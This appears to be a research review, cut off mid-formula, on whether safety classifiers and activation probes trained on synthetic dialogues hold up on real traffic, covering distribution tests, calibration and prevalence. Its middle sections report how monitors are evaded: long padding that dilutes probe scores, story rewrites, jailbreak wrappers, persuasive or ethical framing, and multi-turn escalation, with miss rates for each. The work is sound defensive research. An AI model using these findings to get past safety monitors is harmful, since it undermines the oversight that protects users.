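Counting words or polite phrases reveals only the differences that a researcher thinks to count. *Two-sample tests* avoid this by asking whether two sets of examples could have come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explores a simple version, which uses an ordinary classifier:

1. Collect real messages and generated ones, and label each by its origin.
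2. Train a classifier on part of the pooled set to predict the label.
3. Score the messages left out of training and calculate the AUROC.

The AUROC in this test measures how well the classifier separates real messages from generated ones, not harmful from harmless, so a high value is a bad sign. If real and generated messages had the same distribution, the labels would be arbitrary and the AUROC would be about 0.5.

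A developer can check the procedure by splitting the real messages at random into two halves and training the same classifier to tell them apart. The result should be close to 0.5. Splitting the messages by week instead would show how much real traffic changes over time, which is a more realistic standard for synthetic data.

A result near 0.5 is weaker evidence than a high one, because the classifier may be too crude or the sample too small to find a difference. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the method is unsuitable for small datasets, since it must hold back some of the data for testing.

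*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) applied this test to a simulator for conversational search, in which a user looks for information over several turns. By default, the simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A simple classifier distinguished simulated users from real ones with an AUROC of 0.88, and a stronger one reached 0.94.

The researchers then tried to fix the simulator by changing its prompt. They asked for about 12 words without pleasantries, included examples of real messages, and ran an automated search for better instructions. These changes shortened the simulator's messages to human length, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.85 or above. With the real examples in the prompt, messages averaged 12.3 words and the AUROC was still 0.94. The simulator's short messages focused much less than real users' did on what the user needed to find.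 They shared only 19% of their wording with a full statement of that need, compared with 56% for real users' messages.

Training on real messages worked much better. When Zerhoudi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model this way, the AUROC for telling its messages from real ones fell to 0.45 with the simple classifier and 0.51 with the stronger one. The stronger classifier was sensitive enough to detect a slight change in the politeness of real messages, with an AUROC of 0.99. Three people also tried to pick out the human in 30 pairs of dialogues. They succeeded 28 to 30 times against the default simulator but only 4 to 11 times against the fine-tuned one. Guessing would give about 15, so they usually mistook the fine-tuned model for the person.

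This success may be hard to repeat for safety data. The "real users" in this test were the organisers of a research competition, who wrote the messages for it, and the researchers tested the result on only 82 turns. The users of a public chatbot are far more varied. Fine-tuning also requires real examples of the messages to be imitated, and real harmful conversations are scarce.

### The membership model in medicine

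Medical researchers use nearly the same test to interpret external validation. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes reproducibility, which means that a model performs well on new patients from the same population, from transportability, which means that it performs well in a different but related population. Even at another hospital, a study tests only reproducibility if the patients are much the same as those used to develop the model.

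Debray and colleagues measure how closely the development and validation samples are related by fitting a *membership model*, which uses a patient's characteristics and outcome to predict which sample the patient belongs to. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the samples are closely related. Riley and colleagues repeat the advice to measure this relatedness.

The framework's example is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. The researchers developed it on 1,295 primary care patients and tested it on three other samples. The membership model's AUROC was 0.56 for one primary care sample, so that validation mainly tested reproducibility. The AUROC was 0.68 for a secondary care sample and 0.71 for another primary care sample, so the type of clinic was a poor guide to how similar the patients were. The diagnostic model performed adequately on all three samples.

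Held-out synthetic dialogues test a safety classifier's reproducibility, and real traffic tests its transportability. A two-sample classifier can measure how much the synthetic dialogues differ from real traffic, but it is unlike a membership model in two ways that affect how to interpret its result.

The membership model uses the outcome as an input. But live traffic has no labels, so a two-sample classifier can use only the text and can't detect a policy change that gives the same texts different labels.

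Medical prediction models also use only a few characteristics, and the membership model needs to include little else. If it can separate the samples, they probably differ in something that the prediction model uses or predicts. A text classifier can separate them using anything in the text, including topic and details that have no bearing on harm, such as greetings and punctuation. If half of a synthetic training set is about weapons while most real traffic is about homework and code, an AUROC near 1 would be weak evidence about whether the generated users are realistic. It therefore helps to match the tasks first, as Liu and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues did.

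Even in medicine, a detectable difference between groups of patients doesn't reliably predict that a model will fail. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, 2024) repeatedly tested a model that predicts recovery after a type of stroke, leaving out one of 14 studies each time. In seven of the studies, a second model could distinguish the patients fairly well from those in the other studies. The prediction model's AUROC was 0.84 in one of these seven and 0.52, hardly better than chance, in another.

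### Differences that affect the safety score

Debray and colleagues suggest also comparing the distribution of the prediction model's scores in the two samples. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, because a difference in the text that doesn't affect the scores can't affect the flags.

A developer could compare a classifier's scores on real traffic with its scores on harmless synthetic dialogues without labelling anything. Since almost all real traffic is harmless, the two sets of scores should look similar. If the scores on real traffic are much higher, the classifier will raise more false alarms than expected from the synthetic test. This comparison can't detect missed harm, because harmful conversations are too rare to change the overall distribution.

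The effect of a difference can depend on the setting, as the search experiments illustrate. Zerhoudi and colleagues used the default simulator's queries to estimate how well a search system served its users, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. On one set of topics, where real users' queries scored only 0.016, the simulator's scored 0.136 higher. On an easier set, the simulator caused no detectable error, although that set had only 41 turns. Making the simulator terse corrected the most obvious difference from real users, but only reduced the error on the harder set to 0.087.

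McKenzie and colleagues tested whether some obvious differences affected their activation probes, which detect high-stakes conversations. Their synthetic messages varied in language (English, French, German and Hindi), length (about 20 to 200 words), tone (casual, polite, angry or vulnerable) and form, such as a question or a third-person statement. They trained a probe on one kind of message and tested it on another, such as messages in a different language. None of these factors had a significant effect on accuracy.

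This is encouraging, because a probe that depended on tone or length would probably have failed. But the test can't establish that the probe transfers to real text. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, so the angry ones were imitations of how angry users write. Any shortcut present throughout the dataset, such as the word "emergency" in high-stakes messages, would help the probe in every language and tone, which would look like robustness. In every version of the test, the messages were also single turns with the ambiguous cases removed.

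McKenzie and colleagues separately measured how much their synthetic messages differed from the six outside datasets on which they evaluated the probe. They compared word frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from the training data was 0.02 for held-out synthetic messages and between 0.82 and 2.50 for the outside datasets. Synthetic messages averaged 99 tokens (words or parts of words), while the averages for the outside datasets ranged from 23 to 804, so some outside texts were far longer than any in the length test. The probe's average AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic messages and about 0.916 on the outside datasets.

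The divergence poorly predicts where the probe would perform badly. The outside dataset closest to the training data in word frequencies, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, had a divergence of 0.82, and the probe's AUROC on it was 0.90. The AUROC was higher, at 0.95, on a collection of conversations with an AI assistant that had a divergence of 1.77. One of the six datasets was synthetic, made by other developers to train models to use software tools, and its divergence of 2.11 was higher than that of most of the real ones. Word frequencies depend on subject matter and format as well as on whether a person wrote the text.

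The studies of simulated users cover travel plans, refunds, web searches, code and essays. Liu and colleagues took their WildChat conversations from a subset that excludes toxic ones, which removed many of the users a safety classifier is supposed to find. None of these studies measured how people who want help with something harmful differ from a model's imitation of them, which is the most important comparison.

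Real users with harmful aims may differ from generated ones in the same ways that ordinary users do. If they also write briefly, disclose little and don't explain themselves, their messages will contain less evidence of intent than generated messages, and a classifier trained on generated messages will miss some of the real ones. But they also have reasons to behave unlike other users. Someone trying to get around a safeguard may write at length, invent a sympathetic biography and be scrupulously polite, which is how simulated users already write.

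## Which differences make a classifier misrank conversations

Real conversations differ from generated ones in many ways, so a bad result on real traffic doesn't show which difference caused it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 help isolate the cause by changing one property at a time, such as prompt length, and counting the errors. Not all of them trained their classifiers on synthetic dialogues, but their results are still relevant because synthetic training data tends to have the same limits as the data they used: the texts are short, cover few kinds of conversation and put harmful requests in plain words.

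### Length

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were activation probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes were trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the attacks. The harmless examples included real user traffic with personal information removed.

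The researchers made artificial long prompts for the test by padding short requests with code from public repositories. The requests were not written for this purpose, and the harmless ones were originally real users' coding requests. After padding, the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. None of the attacks in the long test appeared in the short one.

The table shows the percentage of attacks each classifier missed and the percentage of harmless prompts it flagged. The multi-turn conversations in the last two columns were synthetic.

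| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 | 20.85 | 9.84 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
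| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 19.67 |

The probes differ mainly in how they pool, or combine, information from many tokens into one score. The linear probe takes a plain average:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the model's activation at token j, and w is the direction the probe learned in training. Suppose the tokens of a 200-token harmful request score 3 on average, ordinary code scores −2, and the threshold is 0. On its own, the request scores 3 and the probe flags it. Surrounded by 900,000 tokens of code, it scores −1.999, while a harmless request in the same code scores −2. The average scores of two code repositories could easily differ by much more than 0.001, so the score would mostly reflect which code the user had pasted.

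An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens in a text and learns which tokens to weight most. This helps with short texts, but in a long enough text the ordinary tokens still outweigh the revealing ones because there are so many of them. If 20 revealing tokens each get 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they carry 99% of the total weight in a 200-token prompt but only about 2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

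Taking a maximum avoids dilution. The maximum probe in the table has 20 "heads". Each head finds the token that scores highest in its own learned direction, and the probe adds up the 20 scores. Adding harmless code can't lower that sum, and this probe missed none of the long attacks. But every extra token adds another chance of a high score by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a 200-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The 20-head probe flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts and 1.12% of short ones.

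The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd token, but a harmful sentence can still produce a high score because it can fill a whole window. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, even though it was trained on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

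### Bad ranking or a misplaced threshold

Kramár and colleagues report error rates at one threshold per probe, which they set using short prompts. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Some of the misses could therefore come from a misplaced threshold rather than bad ranking.

A classifier's sensitivity *t* and false positive rate *f* at a single threshold limit its possible AUROC, which must lie between *t*(1 − *f*) and 1 − *f*(1 − *t*). For the rolling-window probe on long prompts, *t* is 0.970 and *f* is 0.012, so its AUROC is at least about 0.96 and it must rank long prompts well. For the attention probe, *t* is 0.12 and *f* is 0, which allows any AUROC from 0.12 to 1, so a lower threshold might or might not have improved its detection. The arithmetic of averaging suggests that the linear probe's ranking collapsed, but the published error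 rates can't confirm it.

Better evidence comes from guard models that read the text itself. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed labelled passages from 17 safety benchmarks in harmless Wikipedia text, producing texts of about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 15 guard models, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. From the shortest texts to the longest, the share of harmful texts they flagged fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe texts they passed fell by only 1.3 points.

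For Llama Guard 3, sensitivity fell from 66.1% on short texts to 14.5% on long ones, while the false positive rate fell from 7.9% to 1.8%. Both rates would fall if all scores became lower, so part of the change is a threshold problem. But if the scores of harmful and safe texts follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90 for short texts and 0.77 for long ones. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the extra text also made the ranking worse.

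Chen and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity fell because the text was longer or because a smaller share of it was harmful. In one version, they filled the extra space with harmless text, and sensitivity fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. In the other, they repeated the harmful passage to fill the space, and sensitivity fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so most of the drop in the first version came from the shrinking share of harmful text. For six of the models, hiding everything except the harmful passage raised average sensitivity from 47.8% to 70.2%. Hiding the passage and keeping an equal amount of filler lowered it to 24.0%.

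A more capable classifier may cope better with length. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. Among the models that Chen and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 15 points of sensitivity and WildGuard lost 86, although WildGuard also responded to the longest texts with many answers that the researchers couldn't interpret as a verdict.

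Dilution can occur even in short texts. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe for high-stakes conversations gave a lower score to instructions for harassing people when the request began with a three-day itinerary for Barcelona. Yet on their test sets, average and attention pooling worked better than taking a maximum. Whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole message, and a maximum gives too much weight to a single alarming word. The best pooling method therefore depends on what the classifier has to detect, since a request for malware may occupy one sentence of a long prompt, while a user's growing despair may show only across the whole conversation.

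### Several turns

A conversation can become harmful over several turns without any single message being plainly harmful. To simulate this, Kramár and colleagues generated conversations that start with innocent or ambiguous questions about security and escalate into requests for an attack. They also generated counterparts that develop similarly but never become malicious.

Every classifier in the table missed a larger share of multi-turn attacks than of short ones. The rolling-window probe's miss rate rose from 8.58% to 26.25%. The probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks but still missed 29.34% of multi-turn ones. Another probe, which took the maximum of a moving average, missed only 5.41% of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations.

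*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of harmfulness shifts during a conversation and often doesn't align with its representation for single prompts. A probe that learned its direction from single prompts would then be using the wrong direction by the later turns, which may explain why it misranks conversations.

However, the Gemini experiment can't establish that the number of turns caused the misses. For the length test, the researchers only padded short requests. The multi-turn attacks were new texts, written by a model and designed to hide their purpose at first, so they could be harder for reasons unrelated to turns. The training data also included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The test was small too. Its false positive rates are all multiples of about 1.64%, which suggests it included only 61 harmless conversations.

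The result is still a reason for caution about training classifiers on synthetic dialogues with a single request and a single reply, such as the 53,333 that Martin and Roger generated. These dialogues contain no examples of a request that becomes harmful because of what came before it.

### Kinds of conversation

Conversations with the same label can look very different. Medical notes, a chat about self-harm and a record of an AI agent using software tools can all be labelled high-stakes. A classifier trained on only one of these kinds may not recognise the others.

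Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this with probes for three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and whether a reply followed the user's instruction. The tests used 14 datasets, each representing one kind of conversation, with 6,462 conversations in total. For instruction-following, the kinds included unjustified refusals, answers that contradicted a document the user supplied, and answers to an earlier question instead of the latest one.

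In the transfer test, Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of conversation and measured its AUROC on the other kinds. For the high-stakes probe, this could mean training on doctor–patient dialogues and testing on chatbot conversations. The table gives the median AUROC for three versions of the test. In the first, four language models wrote both the training and test conversations. In the last, both came from existing datasets, which the study calls "real".

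| What the probe detects | Generated training, generated test | Generated training, existing datasets as test | Existing datasets for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

On generated conversations, training a probe on one kind of high-stakes conversation seemed almost enough for it to recognise all the others, but the same probes reached only 0.80 on existing datasets. One possible reason is that a language model writes medical notes and chatbot conversations with much the same cues, so the generated kinds are more alike than the real ones. Testing on generated conversations alone would therefore have been badly misleading about how well the probes transfer, although high-stakes situations transferred best and instruction-following worst in both tests.

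Probes learned each kind of conversation well from examples of that kind, but examples of other kinds were often a poor substitute. When Checkervarty trained probes on existing conversations of the same kind as the test, their AUROC approached 0.99 or 1.00 with enough examples. A typical probe made half of its eventual improvement after 7 to 17 examples of the right kind, whatever it was detecting.

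How much a probe needs training examples of the relevant kind depends on what it is meant to detect. Checkervarty removed that kind from the generated training set and kept the rest. The remaining kinds still gave 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only 67% for instruction-following. With existing conversations instead of generated ones, the figures for harmful replies and instruction-following fell to 76% and 51%. Training on unjustified refusals, for example, apparently does little to help a probe detect answers that contradict their source.

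Developers can ask a generator only for the kinds of conversation they know about. Checkervarty compared prompts that only defined the target with prompts that also described the kinds of conversation in the test data. With 590 generated conversations, adding the description raised the average AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 for instruction-following and from 0.88 to 0.93 for high-stakes situations. It made almost no difference for harmful replies, where the average stayed at 0.89. The gains would probably be smaller for a new product, because Checkervarty wrote the descriptions knowing how the test datasets had been made.

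Those averages also hide poor results on particular datasets. With the detailed prompts, the probes for harmful replies averaged 0.89 across four datasets. They scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on three of them but only 0.74 on the fourth, which consisted of ordinary helpful conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

The existing datasets differ from product traffic. Language models wrote parts of some of them, many harmful replies are deliberately paired with matching harmless ones, and every dataset is split evenly between the two classes. The AUROCs of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59 therefore show how well a probe transfers between these particular datasets. The drop in performance in a live product would depend on which kinds of conversation its users have and how many of those kinds the developer foresaw.

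### A good average with few catches

A classifier can have a high AUROC on outside data and still miss many of the conversations it should flag. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on outside datasets, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language model in the comparison caught 55%.

These figures are compatible because AUROC averages sensitivity over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1% counts for only a hundredth of that average. A classifier that caught nothing until its false positive rate reached 1%, and everything beyond that point, would have an AUROC of 0.99 but be useless to a developer who can't tolerate more than 1% false positives.

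The ranking problem comes from a small group of low-stakes conversations with very high scores. If 1% of low-stakes conversations outrank more than half of the high-stakes ones, the developer must either accept those false positives or miss most of the high-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes did much better at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. They recommend using the probes as a first filter that sends flagged conversations to a stronger classifier, and not as the only safeguard when a flag directly affects a user.

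For strong classifiers, *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* uses a version of the AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. It puts these rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

McKenzie and colleagues' 43% may be a favourable estimate, because the test sets left out ambiguous cases and one set was synthetic. It is also rough for the smaller sets. Each set was half high-stakes and half low-stakes, and the smallest had only 43 low-stakes examples, so one false positive would put its false positive rate above 2%.

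Classifiers can have a much higher false positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues tested classifiers on legitimate security questions, such as requests to explain a famous data breach or check code for vulnerabilities. Their rolling-window probe flagged 6.71% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09%, compared with 0.3%. A product for security professionals could therefore have far more false alarms than a general chatbot, even with the same classifier and threshold.

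### Topic and policy

Training a classifier on one harmful topic can help it detect another. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger trained language models as classifiers on one task and tested them on a different one, changing the written question to match. In the test transcripts, an AI agent sometimes did something dangerous that nobody had requested. Training on synthetic conversations about cyberattacks raised AUROC 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. Less similar material, such as chemical weapons conversations or film reviews, helped less.

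This result is encouraging for a developer who lacks examples of a new harm, but the 75% is a share of the improvement over an untrained classifier, not the percentage of dangerous transcripts caught. The agent transcripts also came from simulated tasks, so the experiment measured transfer from one artificial setting to another.

Martin and Roger found two ways that training on a single topic can make a classifier worse. They call one *overflowing*. A classifier trained to detect cyberattacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation too, although its instructions covered only cyberattacks. It had learned to detect harm in general. This can be a problem because a company may handle other harms with separate classifiers and different thresholds, or may allow some of the content.

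The other failure, *sticking*, occurs when the instructions change but the conversations remain familiar. When asked whether the user was French, a classifier trained on harmful conversations tended to answer yes if the conversation was harmful, although it had answered correctly before that training. Similarly, if a developer rewrites a policy and changes only the classifier's instructions, the classifier could keep applying the old rule. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task.

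This remedy works only for classifiers that can read instructions. A simple activation probe takes no written instructions, so its developer can change what it detects only by retraining it.

### Wording

People can ask for the same harmful thing in many ways. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested how much this variation affects monitors that read a model's activations. They included Latent Guard, a published method that computes one average of the activations for 100 harmful requests and another for 100 harmless ones, then scores a new prompt by how much closer its activations are to the harmful average than to the harmless one.

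The activation monitors ranked 600 new prompts from familiar sources almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The researchers then assembled 2,248 prompts whose wording suggested the wrong label. The harmful requests used slang, misspellings, persuasive justifications or jailbreak wrappers. Some harmless requests also had jailbreak wrappers, and others contained an alarming word, as in a request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder in my essay's opening paragraph".

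Latent Guard's median AUROC across 15 language models fell to 0.62. The researchers compared it with a simple classifier that counts words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. This classifier has no access to the models' activations, but it reached 0.75 and scored higher than Latent Guard for every model. That result is surprising because the test was designed to make individual words misleading.

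The comparison is partly unfair because the word-count classifier learned from 2,000 examples of each class and the original Latent Guard from only 100. But with the same 2,000 examples, Latent Guard still reached only 0.65. A linear probe trained on them reached 0.81, so the activations contain useful information that Latent Guard's averaging misses. Classifiers that used general-purpose text representations instead of the model's activations did about as well as the probe, at 0.79 to 0.81.

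More training data helped Latent Guard with some changes of wording but not others. Slang and misspellings initially lowered its AUROC by 0.08, but by only 0.02 after training on 2,000 examples per class. Persuasive justifications lowered it by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model, and more data did not remove the loss. Training on 2,000 examples per class did remove the loss for the linear probe.

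Reducing one kind of false alarm could increase another. Mishra and colleagues set the linear probe's threshold using only harmless requests that contained alarming words. The probe then caught many more harmful prompts than the models refused, but it flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. Whether a threshold looks good therefore depends on which harmless prompts the developer uses to set it.

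In the Gemini experiment, Kramár and colleagues also tested changes of wording by having Gemini 2.5 Pro work each short attack into a story. They checked that the rewritten requests still led to harmful answers. The rewriting raised the share of attacks missed from 8.58% to 42.46% for the rolling-window probe, and from 8.58% to 20.65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rolling-window probe missed only 2.41% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, perhaps because many of those jailbreaks add suspicious text without disguising the request.

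Alarming words can raise a classifier's score, but other wording can lower it. McKenzie and colleagues found that ethical language could lower their probe's score for an unethical request, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering", and that humour sometimes had the same effect. The researchers wrote these prompts to challenge the probe, so the examples show that such errors are possible but not how often real users cause them.

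### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for length, or more exactly for a small harmful passage in a large harmless text. Two research groups independently found the problem, in probes and in guard models that read text. Chen and colleagues also compared the same harmful passages with and without the surrounding text, which rules out most other explanations. The Gemini test is less conclusive on this point because its long and short attacks were different requests. The main weakness of both experiments is that the long prompts were mostly code or encyclopedia articles, so the performance loss may be smaller or larger when users paste in their own documents.

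Kinds of conversation missing from the training data come next. Checkervarty measured their effect on ranking directly, used several generators, and found the same order of difficulty in generated and existing conversations. But the study covers only three targets and mostly one type of probe, and its results vary too much between targets to predict the loss for a new one.

The evidence that wording can make classifiers misrank conversations is good, since the losses appeared in all 15 models that Mishra and colleagues tested. It is weaker evidence about ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause errors. The evidence on multiple turns is weaker still, because the conversations were synthetic and differed from the short attacks in more than the number of turns. The 75% figure for topic comes from transfer to agent transcripts and may not apply to conversations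 with users.

Several differences between real and generated users remain almost untested. Real users write less, reveal less about themselves and are less polite than most simulated ones, but none of these experiments measured how this affects the ranking of harmful conversations. A direct test would compare a person's version of a harmful request with a model's version, matched for length and topic. Subtle harmful requests also need testing, because the Gemini experiment included difficult harmless questions but drew its short attacks from requests that experts could label as harmful. Researchers have mostly tested these differences separately, but a single real conversation may be long, cover an unforeseen subject and make the user's purpose clear only in the final turn.

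## What rare harm does to probabilities, thresholds and alarms

A classifier can rank real conversations as well as it ranked synthetic ones and still raise mostly false alarms. The table illustrates this with a classifier that flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones in every setting, applied to 100,000 conversations at four prevalences of harm.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Positive predictive value | Flag rate |
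|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 45.5% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If 99 in 100 of a classifier's flags are correct on a balanced test set, 11 in 12 of its flags are wrong when one conversation in a thousand is harmful.

Multiplying odds gives these figures quickly. This classifier is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90. Odds of 1 to 1 become 90 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

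Harm becomes ten times rarer between the last two rows, but the flag rate hardly changes because nearly all the flags in both rows are false alarms. A developer therefore can't estimate how much harm there is by counting flags.

Published test sets contain far more harm than this. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the harmful share of 11 sets used to test guard models. It runs from 13% in ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts from a public chatbot demo, to 100% in two sets of harmful requests. Even on ToxicChat, 93% of the example classifier's flags would be correct.

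A second classifier can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it rechecks the 1,089 conversations flagged at a prevalence of 0.1%, with the same sensitivity of 90% and false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 81 harmful conversations and 10 harmless ones, so 89% of the final flags would be correct. But the first classifier has already misclassified all the harmless conversations in this group, so the second may misclassify more than 1% of them. If it flagged 14% of them, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with legitimate security questions in Kramár and colleagues' test, it would repeat 140 of the false alarms, and only 37% of the final flags would be correct.

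### Correcting a score for prevalence

Probabilities learned on balanced data are also too high for real traffic. If only prevalence changes, a simple formula corrects them. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described it in 2002.

Let π be the prevalence. Let L(x) be the probability of seeing conversation x among harmful conversations, divided by its probability among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is harmful are

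p(harmful | x) / p(harmless | x) = L(x) × π / (1 − π)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

logit p(harmful | x) = ln L(x) + logit(π)

The same equation holds for the training data, with the training prevalence in place of π. If L(x) is the same in both settings, subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

new logit = old logit + logit(new prevalence) − logit(training prevalence)

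Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless dialogues gives a conversation a score of 0.99, but only 0.1% of real conversations are harmful. The score has a logit of 4.60. Correcting for the change in prevalence from 50% (logit 0) to 0.1% (logit −6.91) lowers the logit to −2.31, which is a probability of about 0.09.

| Score after balanced training | Probability of harm at 1% prevalence | Probability of harm at 0.1% prevalence |
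|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The correction moves every logit by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Flagging conversations with a corrected probability above 0.5 selects exactly those with an original score above 0.999.

Most guard models output only a verdict, which mixes the evidence in the text with the prevalence of harm in the training data. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard called LLaDA-Guard that separates the two. It estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and the difference between the two log-likelihoods estimates ln L(x). To turn this into a probability, the paper treats both classes as equally common. An operator who knew the real prevalence could instead add its logit to this estimate. The paper's tests use the ordinary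 threshold of 0.5, partly because the real ratio of harmful to harmless texts is often unknown. The training prevalence is also unclear for many guards, since developers combine datasets with different shares of harm and don't publish all of them.

The correction also needs scores that distinguish between conversations at the top of the range, where 0.99 and 0.999 mean very different things. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its scores were 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, and shifting the logits can't separate conversations with the same score. At a false positive rate of 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

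### Why synthetic data break the assumption

The formula assumes that L(x) is the same in both settings. This holds if harmful and harmless conversations in real traffic each look like their counterparts in the training data. Synthetic dialogues usually match neither kind, because they leave out the borderline and disguised requests that occur in real traffic.

After balanced training, a score of 0.99 means that conversations with that score were 99 times as common among the harmful dialogues as among the harmless ones. Suppose harmless conversations in real traffic get this score five times as often as harmless synthetic ones did, because they include crime fiction and security work. The likelihood ratio L(x) is then about 20 instead of 99, and the probability of harm at 0.1% prevalence is about 2%. Correcting the score only for prevalence would give 9%, which is more than four times too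 high.

The correction can also make a score too low. If real users with harmful aims write short, uninformative messages, many of their conversations may score 0.5. The formula reduces that to 0.1%, the average for all traffic, although the true probability could be well above average. A wrong estimate of prevalence also causes errors. If harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000 instead of the assumed one in 1,000, a score of 0.99 means a 1% chance of harm, not 9%.

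Correcting for prevalence cannot help if the ranking has failed. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on data from a hospital in India where 62.5% of the patients had it. All five reached an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out patients. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, of whom 23.7% had the disease, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing.

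Eniolade had also recalibrated the models on the Indian data, where their average calibration error was then 2 percentage points or less. In Boston the error was 68 to 76 points, and the 39-point fall in prevalence can't account for all of it. The study is an extreme case and weak evidence about medical models in general, because the Boston data lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from India.

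### Levels of calibration

"Calibrated" can mean several things. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguished four levels in 2016, each stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted probability equals the share of cases in which the event occurs.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate overall.
- Moderate calibration: at every predicted probability, the event occurs that often.
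- Strong calibration: this holds for every combination of characteristics, so that 30% of the poems scored at 0.3 are harmful, and 30% of the computer code.

No practical model achieves strong calibration. A safety classifier could be moderately calibrated over all traffic and still overestimate the risk for novelists and underestimate it for people who write in Hindi.

Researchers check weak calibration with two numbers. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the true label from the model's own score:

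logit P(harmful) = a + b × logit(score)

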